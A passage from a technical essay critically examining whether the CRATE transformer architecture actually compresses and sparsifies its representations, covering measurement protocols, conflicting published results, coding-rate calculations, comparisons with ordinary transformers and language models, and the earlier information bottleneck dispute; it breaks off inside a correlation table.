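The same method could in principle use $R^c$ in place of the loss. The constraint would compare $R^c(Z^{\ell+1/2};U^{\ell})$ with $R^c(Z^{\ell};U^{\ell})$, and would have to fix both the tokens' energy and the lengths of the basis vectors, because otherwise the network could satisfy it by shrinking either one. A network trained this way might really compress at each attention step, but its falling $R^c$ would be evidence that the constraint worked, not that the architecture and an ordinary task loss produce compression by themselves, as the derivation of CRATE predicts.

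## Measuring a trained network layer by layer

Tests on a single attention step do not establish what all the layers of a trained network do together. Testing the claims about depth, training and the whole objective requires measuring every layer at several stages of training. Both Yu and colleagues and Hu and colleagues have done this, and they disagree about what training does.

### The protocol

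1. Save the network's weights before the first training update and at several later points, closer together early on. For a run of 150 epochs (passes through the training data), that could be epochs 0, 1, 3, 10, 30, 90 and 150.
2. Run the same fixed set of images through every checkpoint, without random cropping. Use one set from the training data and one that the network has never seen.
3. At each layer, record the tokens before the attention block, between the two blocks, and after the ISTA block.
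4. For each image, compute $R$, $R^c$, the nonzero share and the mean squared token length, and keep the four numbers separate.
5. Average each number over the images and report how much it varies.
6. Train the network again from several random seeds, then repeat at other model sizes.

The output of one layer is the input of the next, so a 12-layer network gives 25 token matrices per image. At the usual size of 384 by 196, these take about 7.5 MB per image in 32-bit numbers, or 7.5 GB for 1,000 images at each checkpoint. Computing the four numbers during the forward pass is easier than storing every matrix. The full matrices can still be kept for a few dozen images, in case someone later wants another precision $\epsilon$.

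A checkpoint from the middle of a training run differs from a finished network because the learning rate is still high. Yu and colleagues trained CRATE-Base to completion three times, reaching ImageNet accuracies of 69.5% with 90 epochs, 70.8% with 150 and 70.9% with 300. Measuring finished runs like these would show whether the layers keep changing after accuracy levels off.

The change in $R^c$ from one layer to the next should be computed for each image, and its spread reported alongside the spread of $R^c$ itself. Suppose $R^c$ has a standard deviation of 40 nats across images and falls by an average of 5 nats between two layers. If each layer is plotted with its mean and standard deviation, the error bars overlap almost completely. But if the fall has a standard deviation of only 3 nats and is roughly normally distributed, $R^c$ fell for about 95% of the images.

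Measuring a thousand images also doesn't show how much the result varies between training runs. Suppose five seeds give average falls of 5, −2, 7, 1 and 4 nats. The mean fall is 3 nats, with a standard error of 1.6, but one of the five networks shows a rise of 2 nats. Training only the first network would have given a fall of 5 nats with an error of about 0.1. Neither Yu and colleagues nor Hu and colleagues mention repeated seeds where they describe their layer curves.

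Another control, which takes almost no extra computation, is to compute $R^c$ for the same tokens on both the layer's own bases (made orthonormal) and random orthonormal bases. This directly tests the argument by CRATE's designers that training fits the subspaces to the tokens. For 196 tokens that each lie in one of six perpendicular subspaces, at the settings used below, $R^c$ can be as low as 583 nats on the right bases but is about 1,000 on random ones. If $R^c$ is no lower on a trained layer's own bases than on random ones, training has not found subspaces that fit.

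### The ImageNet curves

Yu and colleagues measured $R^c$ after each attention block and the share of nonzero entries after each ISTA block, on 1,000 ImageNet images. In a trained CRATE-Small, both fell with depth "in most cases". They report the same behaviour for the Tiny, Base and Large models, and write that models with more layers tend to optimise these terms more effectively. The four sizes also differ in width and number of heads, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the number of layers.

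These results appear as plots, without a table of values, and "most cases" is vague. A 12-layer network has eleven steps from one layer to the next, so "most" could mean six or ten. It would be more useful to report how many steps showed a decrease and how large the total decrease was.

Yu and colleagues also compared networks at different stages of training. Untrained networks did not improve either term effectively, and trained ones did much better. The model is CRATE-Small in the text but CRATE-Base in the figure caption, so a replication should probably run both. They take this result as evidence that training finds better subspaces and dictionaries. That may be right, but $R^c$ could also fall because the tokens or the basis vectors became shorter.

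The share of nonzero entries rose again at the last layer. Yu and colleagues attribute this to the linear classifier that follows. They suggest that the network has to mix its sparse features to predict a class, and that each class may use several features, some of them shared with other classes.

A more mundane explanation is that the classifier uses only the extra classification token, and the ISTA block processes each token separately. So in the last layer, the ISTA block's output for the other 196 tokens has no effect on the loss, and training never adjusts the block's weights to suit them. If the average covers all 197 tokens, more than 99% of the vectors in it are ones the classifier doesn't use. The same is true of $R^c$ after the last attention block.

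Plotting the classification token separately would help decide between these explanations. That token should become less sparse if the network is mixing features to predict the class, but not if the rise comes only from the discarded tokens. CRATE also has a masked autoencoder version, which is trained to reconstruct hidden parts of an image. Its decoder receives every token from the encoder, so a rise at the encoder's last layer could not come from discarded tokens. Until someone checks, it is safest to leave the last layer out of claims about depth.

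Yu and colleagues add heat maps of the tokens, which look sparser and closer to low rank in deeper layers. They interpret the lower rank as tokens settling into subspaces. Each map shows a random 50-by-50 piece of the matrix, so it is only an illustration. Low rank is also ambiguous evidence, because the objective rewards a large $R$.

These measurements support the depth claim and the training claim for two of the three terms. They do not test the block claim, because they cover each block's output but not its input. They do not test the whole-objective claim either, because they leave out $R$.

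### The CIFAR curves

Hu and colleagues measured the whole objective. They trained CRATE and the variants CRATE-C, CRATE-N and CRATE-T on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two collections of small photographs with 10 and 100 classes. Each network had 12 layers, a width of 384 and six subspaces, and trained for 200 epochs. At each layer and at several epochs, they computed the SRR measure on training images:

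$$\lambda\|Z^{\ell}\|_0 + R^c(Z^{\ell};U^{\ell}) - R(Z^{\ell}), \qquad \lambda = 0.1.$$

Lower values of the measure are better. In the untrained networks, the measure fell almost steadily over the first nine layers and then rose. As training proceeded, it got worse, rising at every layer in all four variants and on both datasets, except in the last few layers of CRATE-C.

So the depth claim holds for the whole objective over the first nine layers of a network with random weights, but the training claim fails, and the network scores best on this measure before any training. This fits poorly with the account in which the forward pass optimises the objective and the backward pass learns better subspaces for doing so.

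Hu and colleagues suggest that the untrained network compresses too much. Its representations settle near a local minimum of the measure within a few layers, and useful information may be lost. Training then raises the measure to recover the information the classifier needs.

This is plausible, but the curves alone cannot establish it. The measure subtracts $R$, so it can be low because $R$ is high, in which case the tokens are spread out and little information has been lost. It can also be low because many entries are zero. Showing excessive compression would require plotting the terms separately and finding a low $R$ in the untrained network. Another test would be to train a linear classifier on each layer's tokens. If the untrained network discards information, the classifier's accuracy should fall with depth in that network and fall less in the trained one.

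In untrained networks, the measure fell both in CRATE-C, which adds the attention output, and in CRATE-N, which subtracts it, so the direction of the attention step can hardly be the main cause of the fall. Hu and colleagues suspect that the ReLU in the ISTA block also helps to compress the tokens, but leave this for future work. A rough calculation supports their suspicion and also shows a problem with adding the three terms together.

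### How large the terms are

The calculation uses the settings of the attention-only experiment ($N=196$, $d=384$, six perpendicular subspaces, $\beta=1$ and $\alpha=6$), with tokens of squared length 384. The table compares two arrangements of these tokens, in nats:

| Arrangement | $R$ | $R^c$ | $R-R^c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perpendicular tokens, spread evenly over all six subspaces | 758.8 | 1,014.4 | −255.6 |
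| Perpendicular tokens, each inside one subspace | 758.8 | 583.4 | 175.4 |

The first row gives the value of $R-R^c$ expected if the subspaces were unrelated to the tokens. It is negative because 196 tokens can fill at most 196 directions, while their projections fill all 64 directions of each of the six subspaces. The second row gives the highest possible value at this total energy. Going from no structure to perfect structure raises $R-R^c$ by 431 nats.

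With $\lambda=0.1$, the sparsity penalty on a matrix of this size can reach 7,526 nats. The whole gain of 431 nats therefore equals the effect of a 5.7-percentage-point change in the share of nonzero entries.

A network could therefore learn perfect subspaces and still score worse. Suppose training moves the tokens from the first row to the second, while the nonzero share rises from 40% to 46%. The $R^c$ term lowers the measure by 431 nats, but the count raises it by 452, so the total worsens by about 21. Anyone looking only at the total would conclude that training had damaged the representation.

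This depends on whether the count is divided by anything before it enters the sum:

| Count in the measure | Largest penalty at $\lambda=0.1$ (nats) | Effect of one percentage point (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| Undivided | 7,526 | 75 |
| Divided by the number of tokens, $N$ | 38.4 | 0.38 |
| Divided by the number of entries, $dN$ | 0.1 | 0.001 |

The SRR measure mostly reflects the number of zeros if the count of nonzero entries is left undivided. If the count is divided by $dN$, as in the plots by Yu and colleagues, sparsity has almost no effect on the measure. Dividing by $N$ is arguably the most natural choice, because $R$ and $R^c$ are rates per token and the penalty would be too.

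The formula that Hu and colleagues print does not divide the count. Anyone building on their curves should check in the code that the measurement follows the formula, because the interpretation changes completely if it does not. Their settings for the CIFAR runs omit the number of tokens, but this matters less, because even with 64 tokens per image, an undivided penalty could reach 2,458 nats, while $R^c$ for evenly spread tokens would be about 800.

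Now apply a ReLU, and nothing else, to 196 random tokens whose entries have mean 0 and variance 1. The approximate values are:

| | Before the ReLU | After the ReLU |
|---|---|---|
| $R^c$ | 980 | 790 |
| $R$ | 730 | 625 |
| $0.1\,\lVert Z\rVert_0$ | 7,526 | 3,763 |
| SRR measure | 7,780 | 3,930 |

The ReLU lowers $R^c$ by about 190 nats. About 130 of these come from shorter tokens, because the ReLU removes half the energy. The other 60 come from rearranging the tokens, because all entries are now zero or positive, so the tokens share a large common component. So the ReLU does compress in this simple case, as suspected, but 98% of the improvement in the total comes from the zeros.

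Repeated layers can add to this effect. In the earlier example with only mean subtraction and a ReLU, the nonzero share fell from 50% to 21% over four layers without any learning. At this size, that lowers an undivided penalty by about 2,180 nats, five times the gain from perfect subspaces. In a real CRATE, the attention outputs and the dictionary step may offset this. Still, if the count was undivided, the ReLU alone could easily cause the measure to fall in untrained networks, and the fall would be little evidence of compression.

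### Why the two studies disagree about training

The disagreement is unlikely to be noise. Yu and colleagues found consistent layer curves at four model sizes, and Hu and colleagues found nearly the same effect of training in eight networks. But the two groups measured different things, on different tokens, in networks that they trained differently:

| | Yu and colleagues | Hu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
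| Quantity | $R^c$ and nonzero share, plotted separately | One sum, which also includes $-R$ |
| Tokens for $R^c$ | After the attention block | After the whole layer |
| Images | ImageNet, training and validation | CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, training only |
| Network size | Small or Base for the training comparison | Tiny |
| Training | Lion optimiser, weight decay 0.5, 150 epochs | Adam optimiser, 200 epochs |
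| Effect of training | Both terms improve | The sum gets worse |

How serious the conflict is depends mostly on whether the count of nonzero entries was divided. If it was not, the CIFAR curves mainly track that count, and their rise most likely means that training made the tokens less sparse, whereas on ImageNet it made them sparser. The usual problems with coding rates could not then explain the conflict, because both groups count zeros after the ISTA block, and the number of exact zeros does not depend on $\epsilon$, token length or the choice of bases. The cause would have to be the data, the size of the network or how it was trained, and the theory does not predict that any of these should reverse the effect.

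If the count was divided by $dN$, both results can be true. The CIFAR curves would then show $R^c-R$, and training could lower $R^c$ while lowering $R$ by more. Suppose $R^c$ falls from 1,000 to 800 nats and $R$ from 760 to 500. $R^c$ improves by 200 nats, but the difference worsens from 240 to 300. Cross-entropy gives some reason to expect this, since it tends to bunch representations together. The deeper heat maps also look low-rank, which suggests a small $R$, although they compare layers rather than stages of training. This outcome seems slightly better for CRATE's designers, but the network would still be moving away from its full objective as it learned.

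Where each group measured $R^c$ also matters. The tokens after a whole layer have just passed through a ReLU, which alone accounted for 190 nats in the example above. If training changes how much the ReLU removes, $R^c$ changes after the layer but not necessarily after the attention block.

Training can also change $R^c$ by changing the lengths of the basis vectors. The published pseudocode follows the PyTorch software library, whose default starting values give each basis vector a length of about 0.58. If training only stretched these vectors to length 1, $R^c$ for the evenly spread tokens above would rise from about 805 to 1,014 nats, even though no token had moved.

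The two training recipes may push the lengths of the basis vectors in different directions. Weight decay shrinks every weight it applies to by a small proportion at each step. At the ImageNet settings, decay alone would reduce a weight to less than 1% of its starting size over the run, and only the updates from the loss counteract this. Hu and colleagues list no weight decay for the CIFAR runs. Shorter basis vectors on ImageNet and longer ones on CIFAR would produce the reported difference in $R^c$, regardless of how the tokens changed. This is speculation, but recomputing both sets of curves with orthonormal bases would test it.

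LayerNorm causes a similar problem. In the pseudocode, the ISTA block starts from the tokens after LayerNorm, with no skip connection around LayerNorm, so its learned scales largely determine the norms of the tokens leaving the block. If training changes those scales, the next layer's raw $R$ and $R^c$ change too. Rescaling the tokens, as before, removes this effect.

Most of this could be settled by training CRATE-Tiny on CIFAR-10 with each of the two recipes, using several seeds, and recording all the terms separately after both blocks. The network has about six million parameters, so this takes little compute. If the nonzero share rises during training with one recipe and falls with the other, the conflict comes from optimisation. If it falls with both while $R$ shrinks faster than $R^c$, the two groups were describing the same behaviour. If neither happens, the next thing to vary is the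 dataset.

### Other training goals and language models

In the long version of their paper, Yu and colleagues also train CRATE in several other ways, including as a masked autoencoder, with DINO (a self-supervised method that learns from different crops of the same image), and as two kinds of language model. But their main layer-by-layer analysis mostly covers the image classifiers. Running the protocol on all these networks would test the designers' argument that many training tasks produce compact, sparse representations. If the curves look alike under every training goal, the architecture probably determines most of their shape; otherwise, the training loss matters more than the derivation suggests.

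In their abstract, Yu and colleagues write that CRATE learns to compress and sparsify representations of text as well as images. Their main results for the language models are losses and task scores. Their GPT-style model, which predicts the next word, has 60 million parameters and reaches a cross-entropy of 3.37 on web text, against 3.04 for an ordinary GPT-2 with 64 million (lower is better). This is decent for a new design, but a network can predict text well without lowering $R^c$ at any layer. These scores are therefore weak support for the claim that text representations become more compressed and sparse with depth. Testing that claim requires the same layer-by-layer curves as for images.

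For text, the tester should fix $\epsilon$ and let $\beta$ vary with $N$, because texts differ in length and a fixed $\beta$ would measure long texts with a smaller tolerated error than short ones. The tester should also leave out padding tokens, which only bring short texts up to a common length, because their many identical vectors would make the representation look more compact than it is.

A GPT-style model also has a causal mask, which stops each token from using later ones. The tenth token cannot move towards the five-hundredth, so the attention block does not even approximate a gradient step on the $R^c$ of the whole text. A fairer test is to compute $R^c$ separately on the first 64, 256 and 1,024 tokens and check whether the trend with depth is the same for each. The longest of these has more tokens than a model of width 768 has dimensions, so $R$ can reflect the full width of the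 network.

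## Comparing with networks not built for the objective

A fall in $R^c$ and the nonzero share supports CRATE's design only if the fall is larger than in networks without that design. Testing this requires measuring other networks in the same way, which is difficult because a standard transformer has no subspace bases on which to compute $R^c$.

### Comparisons and the explanations they test

Each comparison tests a different rival explanation for CRATE's falling curves:

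| Comparison | Rival explanation | The rival fails if |
|---|---|---|
| Standard transformer of equal size | Any trained transformer does this | the standard transformer's terms do not fall |
| CRATE with random $U$, frozen during training | Any subspaces would do | $R^c$ falls less than with learned $U$ |
| CRATE trained on shuffled labels or random images | Training does this on any data | the terms stop falling |
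| CRATE with one block removed or replaced | The other block does all the work | the fall shrinks |

"Equal size" needs a definition, because a standard transformer has many more parameters than CRATE at the same width and depth. It uses separate attention matrices and a wide MLP. In the long version of their paper, Yu and colleagues list 102.6 million parameters for ViT-Base and 38.8 million for CRATE-Base. For coding rates, the most important things to match are the width, the number of heads and the number of tokens, since these set the scale of both rates. The training data and optimiser should match too.

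Freezing $U$ is a stronger test than measuring a finished network on random bases, because the rest of the network can still learn to move tokens towards the subspaces that $U$ defines. If $R^c$ falls as far as it does when $U$ is learned, the layers may still be compressing, but the fall is no longer evidence that backpropagation finds good subspaces.

Shuffling the labels keeps every image but breaks the link between images and classes. If the curves keep their shape, CRATE's subspaces may still be fitting low-dimensional structure in the images. Training on images made of random pixels removes that structure too. If the curves keep their shape under both changes, they must come mainly from the architecture or the training process.

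Replacing a block works better than removing it. Without the ISTA block, CRATE has no ReLU, so nearly every entry is nonzero and only $R^c$ is worth measuring. Without attention, the classification token receives no information about the image, so the network cannot classify. Yu and colleagues instead trained CRATE-MLP, which has an ordinary MLP in place of the ISTA block, and CRATE-MHSA, which has ordinary attention in place of MSSA. Together with CRATE and a ViT, these cover all four combinations of blocks. They compared the four networks on accuracy, object detection and segmentation, but the same networks could also be compared layer by layer. For example, if $R^c$ fell in CRATE and CRATE-MLP but not in the other two, the likely cause would be the shared projection in MSSA.

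### Finding bases for a standard transformer

Each head of a standard transformer has separate query, key and value matrices instead of one shared $U_k$. Each workaround for this difference biases the comparison.

**Taking the bases from the query, key or value matrix.** The value matrix is perhaps the closest counterpart to $U_k$, because attention averages the tokens' value projections. However, the raw matrices are unusable because their scale is arbitrary. Multiplying a head's query matrix by 10 and dividing its key matrix by 10 leaves every dot product between queries and keys unchanged, so the network's outputs stay the same. But $R^c$ measured on the query matrices rises by up to $\log 10 = 2.3$ nats per direction, or 884 nats over 384 directions. Replacing each matrix with an orthonormal basis for the subspace it reads from removes this problem.

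That still leaves three subspaces per head. If $A$ and $B$ are orthonormal bases for two of them, their overlap is

$$\|A^{\top}B\|_F^2 / p,$$

which is 1 if the subspaces are identical and about $p/d$ if they are unrelated, or one sixth at the usual size. An overlap near 1 for all three pairs means that a single $U_k$ describes the head well. An overlap near one sixth means that any single choice is arbitrary.

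This workaround tends to make the standard transformer look worse than CRATE. The standard transformer isn't designed to use one subspace for all three purposes, and several of its heads can read from the same directions, which $R^c$ then counts more than once. It is best to report all three versions and to use orthonormal bases for CRATE too.

**Fitting the bases to the activations.** A tester can assign each token to the nearest of $K$ subspaces, refit each subspace to its tokens, and repeat until the assignments settle. The fit should maximise the energy the subspaces capture. Minimising $R^c$ directly could select directions in which the tokens have little energy, making $R^c$ low even if the network has not compressed them.

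Fitted bases make any network look compressed, because the fitting algorithm will find some structure even in noise. The bias is extreme for a single image. If we divide its 196 tokens into six groups of at most 33, each group fits exactly inside a 64-dimensional subspace, whatever the tokens are. The bases should therefore be fitted to the pooled tokens of many images, and compression should be measured on other images. Fitting the same number of subspaces to random Gaussian tokens with the same covariance gives a baseline. We should also fit bases for CRATE, because otherwise we would be comparing subspaces fitted to the other network's tokens with subspaces that CRATE learned for a classification loss.

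$R$, effective rank and matrix-based entropy need no bases, so they work for any network. They can show that two networks differ, but not which is closer to the objective, because the objective rewards overall spread. *Does Representation Matter?* (2024) likens matrix-based entropy to a log-determinant entropy, $\log\det K - \log 2$, where $K$ is the matrix of dot products between tokens. This resembles $R$ but lacks the added identity matrix, so it is minus infinity whenever there are more tokens than dimensions. Unlike matrix-based entropy, it also depends on the lengths of the token vectors.

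The alternative is to change the comparison network instead of the measure. CRATE-MLP keeps the shared bases, so $R^c$ is defined the same way as for CRATE. Comparing the two cannot show what ordinary attention would do, but it cleanly tests whether the ISTA block contributes to the fall in $R^c$.

### The vision transformers in the CRATE paper

In an appendix to the long version, Yu and colleagues compare CRATE-Small with two standard transformers, ViT-Small and ViT-Base, though in the text they mention only a pretrained ViT-Base from a public library. For each network, they plot $R^c$ after the attention block and the share of nonzero entries after the MLP or ISTA block. They also plot the share of entries with absolute values below 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1. They conclude that the ordinary ViT "does not optimize" sparse rate reduction, whereas both terms fall with depth in CRATE.

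This is the most direct published evidence for the specificity claim, but it is weak. The results are curves without a table of values, so they do not give the size of the difference. The appendix also doesn't specify which bases were used to compute the ViT's $R^c$. If they came from raw query, key or value matrices, the curve could reflect the arbitrary scale of those matrices at each layer. ViT-Base also has several times as many parameters as CRATE-Small, so the comparison doesn't control for network size.

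The architectures of CRATE and ViT determine in advance which has the smaller share of nonzero entries. CRATE's tokens have just passed through a ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. A ViT layer ends by adding the MLP's output to the token, with no ReLU afterwards, so its tokens contain almost no exact zeros at any depth.

The cut-offs of 1.0, 0.5 and 0.1 are meant to make the comparison fairer, but the result of any absolute cut-off depends on the norm of the token vectors. Each ViT block adds to the token, so norms can grow with depth, which would by itself make the ViT look less sparse in deeper layers. A Gini or Hoyer index would avoid this problem.

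A better control would be a standard transformer with a ReLU applied to the tokens at the end of each layer. If its share of nonzero entries fell as far as CRATE's, the sparsity would come from where the ReLU is placed rather than from the sparse-coding derivation.

### Sparse activations without a sparsity objective

Ordinary transformers become very sparse in the hidden units of their MLPs, though not in the tokens that pass between layers. An MLP multiplies each token by one matrix, applies an activation function, and multiplies the result by a second matrix. The hidden units are the outputs of the activation function. In *The Lazy Neuron Phenomenon*, Li, You and colleagues (2022) mainly studied T5-Base, a language model, and ViT-B/16, an image classifier, which both have 3,072 hidden units in each MLP. They replaced the ViT's GELU activation with ReLU so that they could count zeros, and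 this lowered its accuracy on ImageNet-21k, a larger version of ImageNet, only from 47.78% to 47.58%.

Trained T5-Base and ViT models have sparse activations, although neither their architecture nor their loss was designed to produce sparsity. In T5-Base, about 50% of the hidden units were active before training, as expected for a ReLU with random weights. After training, the average over all layers was 2.7%, or about 83 units per token, with a range from 1.1% in the sparsest layer to 12.0% in the densest. In the trained ViT, the average was 6.3%.

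Dead units do not explain the result. Li and colleagues checked every unit in the first layer of a pretrained T5 on 409,600 tokens. Each was active on at least one token, and about 93.5% were active on fewer than a tenth of the tokens.

They then tested three possible causes by changing the ViT's training data:

- **Labels.** With up to 70% of the labels replaced at random, the network became sparser. With all of them replaced, the early layers became sparser and the later ones denser, but fewer than 10% of units were active in every layer.
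- **Natural images.** With random pixels in place of photographs, the first four layers became sparser and the last few denser. Again, every layer stayed below 10%.
- **Spare capacity.** With an endless supply of random images and labels, so that the network never saw the same example twice, the middle layers rose to between about 10% and 20%. This is much denser than usual but still far below 50%.

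All three affect how sparse the network becomes, but none accounts for the sparsity. Li and colleagues suggest that it comes from the training process itself, and prove a limited result in support. Suppose a network ends in a ReLU followed by a linear layer with random weights that average zero. Each active unit then adds a random vector to the output, which is unrelated to the correct answer and so increases the error on average. Gradient descent therefore tends to shrink active units at the start of training, for both squared error and cross-entropy. The theorem does not cover later training, when the weights are no longer independent of the labels, and it does not show that the units shrink all the way to zero.

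The end of CRATE's image classifier almost matches the arrangement in the theorem, since its last ISTA block finishes with a ReLU and a linear classifier follows. Training could therefore start to shrink the activations there whether or not the block works as a sparse-coding step, which makes the drop in CRATE's share of nonzero activations during training on ImageNet weak evidence for the derivation. Repeating the random-label and random-image experiments on CRATE would show how much of the drop depends on structure in the data.

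Two other features of CRATE's curves have counterparts in ordinary transformers. Yu and colleagues report that larger CRATE models tend to improve the terms of their objective more effectively, and Li and colleagues found that deeper and wider T5 models have a smaller share of active units. In a 32-layer T5, many middle layers had fewer than 1% of their units active. CRATE's nonzero share rises at the last layer, and in T5 and ViT the first and last few layers were also denser than the middle ones.

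The comparison is imperfect because the two measurements concern different vectors. CRATE passes sparse tokens from layer to layer, while an ordinary transformer's sparse vector exists only inside the MLP, where the second matrix turns it back into a dense one. Still, training and depth can make either kind of vector sparser, so a falling curve does not show that the objective caused the sparsity.

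More recent language models mostly use smooth activation functions, so they have no exact zeros to count. *Universal Properties of Activation Sparsity in Modern Large Language Models* tested how many entries a model can do without, using Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion parameters, Llama 3.1, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5. The share of dispensable entries tended to rise with model size and was highest for the MLP's hidden units.

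The vector entering the MLP tolerated about as much removal as the vector just after the activation function, except perhaps in the largest models. So this kind of sparsity does not depend on an activation function that pushes values towards zero. The activations of larger models also had a lower effective rank relative to their width. By these two measures at least, ordinary language models become sparser and more compact as they grow, even though their design objective targets neither property.

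### Compactness by depth in language models

Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, measured compactness through all the layers of several language models. They computed matrix-based entropy of order 1 on the tokens of one text at a time, so a low value means that most of the energy lies in a few directions. The shape of the curve depended on the model:

- In Pythia, which predicts the next token, entropy dropped sharply in the middle layers and then recovered.
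- In BERT, which fills in missing words and can see the whole text, it stayed high throughout.
- In Mamba, which processes text without attention, the curve was flatter than Pythia's.

The drop in Pythia deepened during training and was larger in bigger models. Skean and colleagues also found it in AIM, an image model that predicts the next patch, but did not find the same pattern in four other vision transformers, including an ordinary ViT. They conclude that next-token training causes the drop, whether the data is text or images.

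If that is right, a CRATE trained to classify images and a CRATE trained to predict text should have differently shaped curves, even though their layers come from the same derivation. Each should therefore be compared with a standard transformer trained for the same goal. Comparing a CRATE language model with a ViT would mix the effects of the training goal and the design.

The same pattern appears in newer models. *Surfing the Activation Wave* (2026) reports that entropy in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct starts high, drops sharply and then rises to a peak around layer 27. In Qwen3-4B-Instruct, entropy also starts high, falls and rises again, peaking at layer 28.

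*Attention Sinks and Compression Valleys in LLMs* (Queipo-de-Llano, Arroyo and colleagues, 2025) traced the drop in entropy to a single token, although the drop and later rise look like compression followed by expansion. In the middle layers of many language models, the vector for the token that marks the start of the text grows to a thousand or more times its earlier length. If its squared length is $c$ times that of all the other tokens together, at least $c/(c+1)$ of the total squared length lies in one direction. When $c$ is large, entropy has to be low however the other tokens are arranged.

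A small example shows how strong the effect is. Take 100 perpendicular tokens of length 1, then lengthen one of them to 100 and leave the other 99 alone. The table also gives $R$ with $\alpha = 1$, before and after rescaling all the tokens by one number so that their mean squared length is 1:

| Tokens | Entropy (nats) | $R$ | $R$ after rescaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| All of length 1 | 4.61 | 34.7 | 34.7 |
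| One lengthened to 100 | 0.10 | 38.9 | 2.8 |

The entropy falls as if the tokens had gone from filling 100 directions to filling about one, but the raw coding rate rises slightly, as if they had spread out. Rescaling is usually a good way to remove the effect of length, but here it makes the problem worse because it shrinks the 99 ordinary tokens almost to nothing. The remedy is to plot the longest token's share of the total energy and to repeat every measurement without that token.

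Queipo-de-Llano and colleagues also tested the explanation by intervention. In LLaMA3 8B, they removed only what the first layer's MLP adds to the opening marker. The marker stayed within twice the length of other tokens, and entropy stayed at 0.4 to 0.5 bits instead of falling to 0.02. In models where the marker grows in several stages, they had to remove all the stages to eliminate the drop in entropy. This intervention is much stronger evidence than a correlation between two curves, and the CRATE literature mostly lacks such tests.

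Their explanation also fits a puzzling result in *Layer by Layer*. Skean and colleagues measured entropy at several points inside each layer and found the sharp drop only after the skip connections, which add a block's output to the existing tokens. The normalised tokens that enter attention showed only mild compression. Normalisation gives all tokens similar lengths, so one very long token can no longer dominate the measure.

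Other estimators can give a different trend. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (2025) trained a small network to turn hidden states of Llama 3.2-1B into binary codes, then used those codes to estimate entropy at the same position across 262,144 sentences. By this measure, deeper layers carry more information. The two results need not conflict, because tokens within one text can share a dominant direction while the states at a given position vary widely between texts.

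These curves don't measure $R^c$, so they don't directly contradict the CRATE results. But they show that a curve of compactness against depth can have a pronounced shape that repeats across many models for a reason that has little to do with how most of the tokens are arranged.

### The information bottleneck dispute

Researchers have argued over measured compression in neural networks before. In 2015, Tishby and Zaslavsky proposed the information bottleneck as a theory of deep learning, in which a good representation keeps as much information as possible about the label and as little as possible about the input. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported in 2017 that the layers of small networks first gain information about the label, then spend most of training losing information about the input. They called this second phase compression and linked it to the network's ability to handle new data.

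They used tanh, an activation function that levels off at −1 and 1, and estimated information by sorting each unit's output into 30 equal bins. Suppose a unit receives the values 1 and 2 for two different inputs. Its outputs, 0.76 and 0.96, fall into different bins, so the estimate counts the inputs as distinguishable. If training then triples the unit's weights, the outputs become 0.995 and 0.99999, which both fall into the last bin. The estimated information drops from one bit to zero, although the outputs still differ. With a ReLU, the outputs would go from 1 and 2 to 3 and 6, and bins of the same width would still separate them.

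Saxe and colleagues made this argument in *On the Information Bottleneck Theory of Deep Learning* (2018). They found that the compression phase appeared with tanh but generally not with ReLU, and that networks could perform well on new data without it. Goldfeld and colleagues largely resolved the dispute in *Estimating Information Flow in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They pointed out that in a network without randomness, the true information about a continuous input is typically infinite or does not depend on the weights, so training cannot reduce it gradually. The binned estimate instead measured how tightly the outputs for different inputs cluster. When they added noise to the units to make the information well defined, they found that compression could occur and that clustering caused it.

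So the original curves reflected a real change in the network, but it was wrong to describe that change as "losing information about the input". The description of CRATE may need the same correction. Its precision $\epsilon$ has much the same role as the bin width, since both determine which differences between representations count. Its ReLU produces zeros much as tanh produced crowded bins. Repeating the 2017 measurement with another activation function and several bin widths would have taken little work and exposed the problem. The equivalent check for CRATE is to vary $\epsilon$ and to measure the networks with replaced blocks.

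Something similar happened with language models in 2025, when a drop first interpreted as an information bottleneck turned out to depend on one token with a very large norm. Shwartz-Ziv is an author of both papers. In each case, researchers made progress by replacing the word "compression" with a specific geometric description, such as outputs crowding together or one token's norm growing much larger than the rest, which others could test by changing the network. For CRATE, such a claim would be that each token's energy concentrates in one learned subspace, and that this happens less when ordinary attention replaces the MSSA block.

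## Testing whether the objective affects accuracy

A network could compress and sparsify its tokens exactly as designed and still be no better at classifying images. In their textbook, Buchanan and colleagues ask whether CRATE models "learn good features by optimizing the sparse rate reduction". They start their answer with curves of the compression and sparsity terms, which fall from layer to layer. Those curves can show that the network optimises the terms, but not that optimising them makes the features good.

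Testing the link to accuracy involves three separate questions:

- Among trained networks, do those with a better SRR measure generalise better?
- Does accuracy improve if training also pushes the SRR measure down?
- Do networks that follow the derivation more closely classify better?

Hu and colleagues ran experiments on all three, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100.

### Correlation across 64 networks

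To answer the first question, Hu and colleagues trained 64 networks on CIFAR-10. They varied the batch size (64 or 128), the learning rate ($2\times10^{-5}$ or $10^{-4}$), the width (384 or 768), the dropout rate (0 or 0.1) and the model type (CRATE, CRATE-C, CRATE-N or CRATE-T). They stopped training each network when its cross-entropy loss reached 0.01. For each network, they compared the SRR measure, averaged over layers, with the generalisation gap, which is the validation loss minus the training loss.

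They measured the agreement with Kendall's rank correlation coefficient. For every pair of networks, we check whether the one with the higher SRR measure also has the larger gap:

$$\tau = \frac{\text{pairs that agree} - \text{pairs that disagree}}{\text{all pairs}}.$$

The coefficient is 1 if the two rankings are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and about 0 if they are unrelated. Hu and colleagues also computed it for one factor at a time, comparing only networks that differ in that factor, and averaged the four results.

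They compared the SRR measure with 22 others. The two strongest of these were inverse margin, which is low when the correct class scores well above the runner-up, and a flatness measure, which is low when large random changes to the weights barely raise the training loss.

| | SRR, width 384 | Inverse margin, 384 | Flatness, 384 | SRR, width 768 | Inverse margin, 768 | Flatness, 768 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
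| Batch size | −0.067 | −0.067 | −0.267 | 0.125 | −0.125 | 0.000 |
| Learning rate | 0.467 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.500 | 0.375 | 0.375 |
| Dropout | 0.333 | 0.467 | 0.333 | 0.250 | 0.625 | 0.688 |
| Model type | 0.714 | 0.238 | 0.455 | 0.375 | −0.208 | 0.573 |
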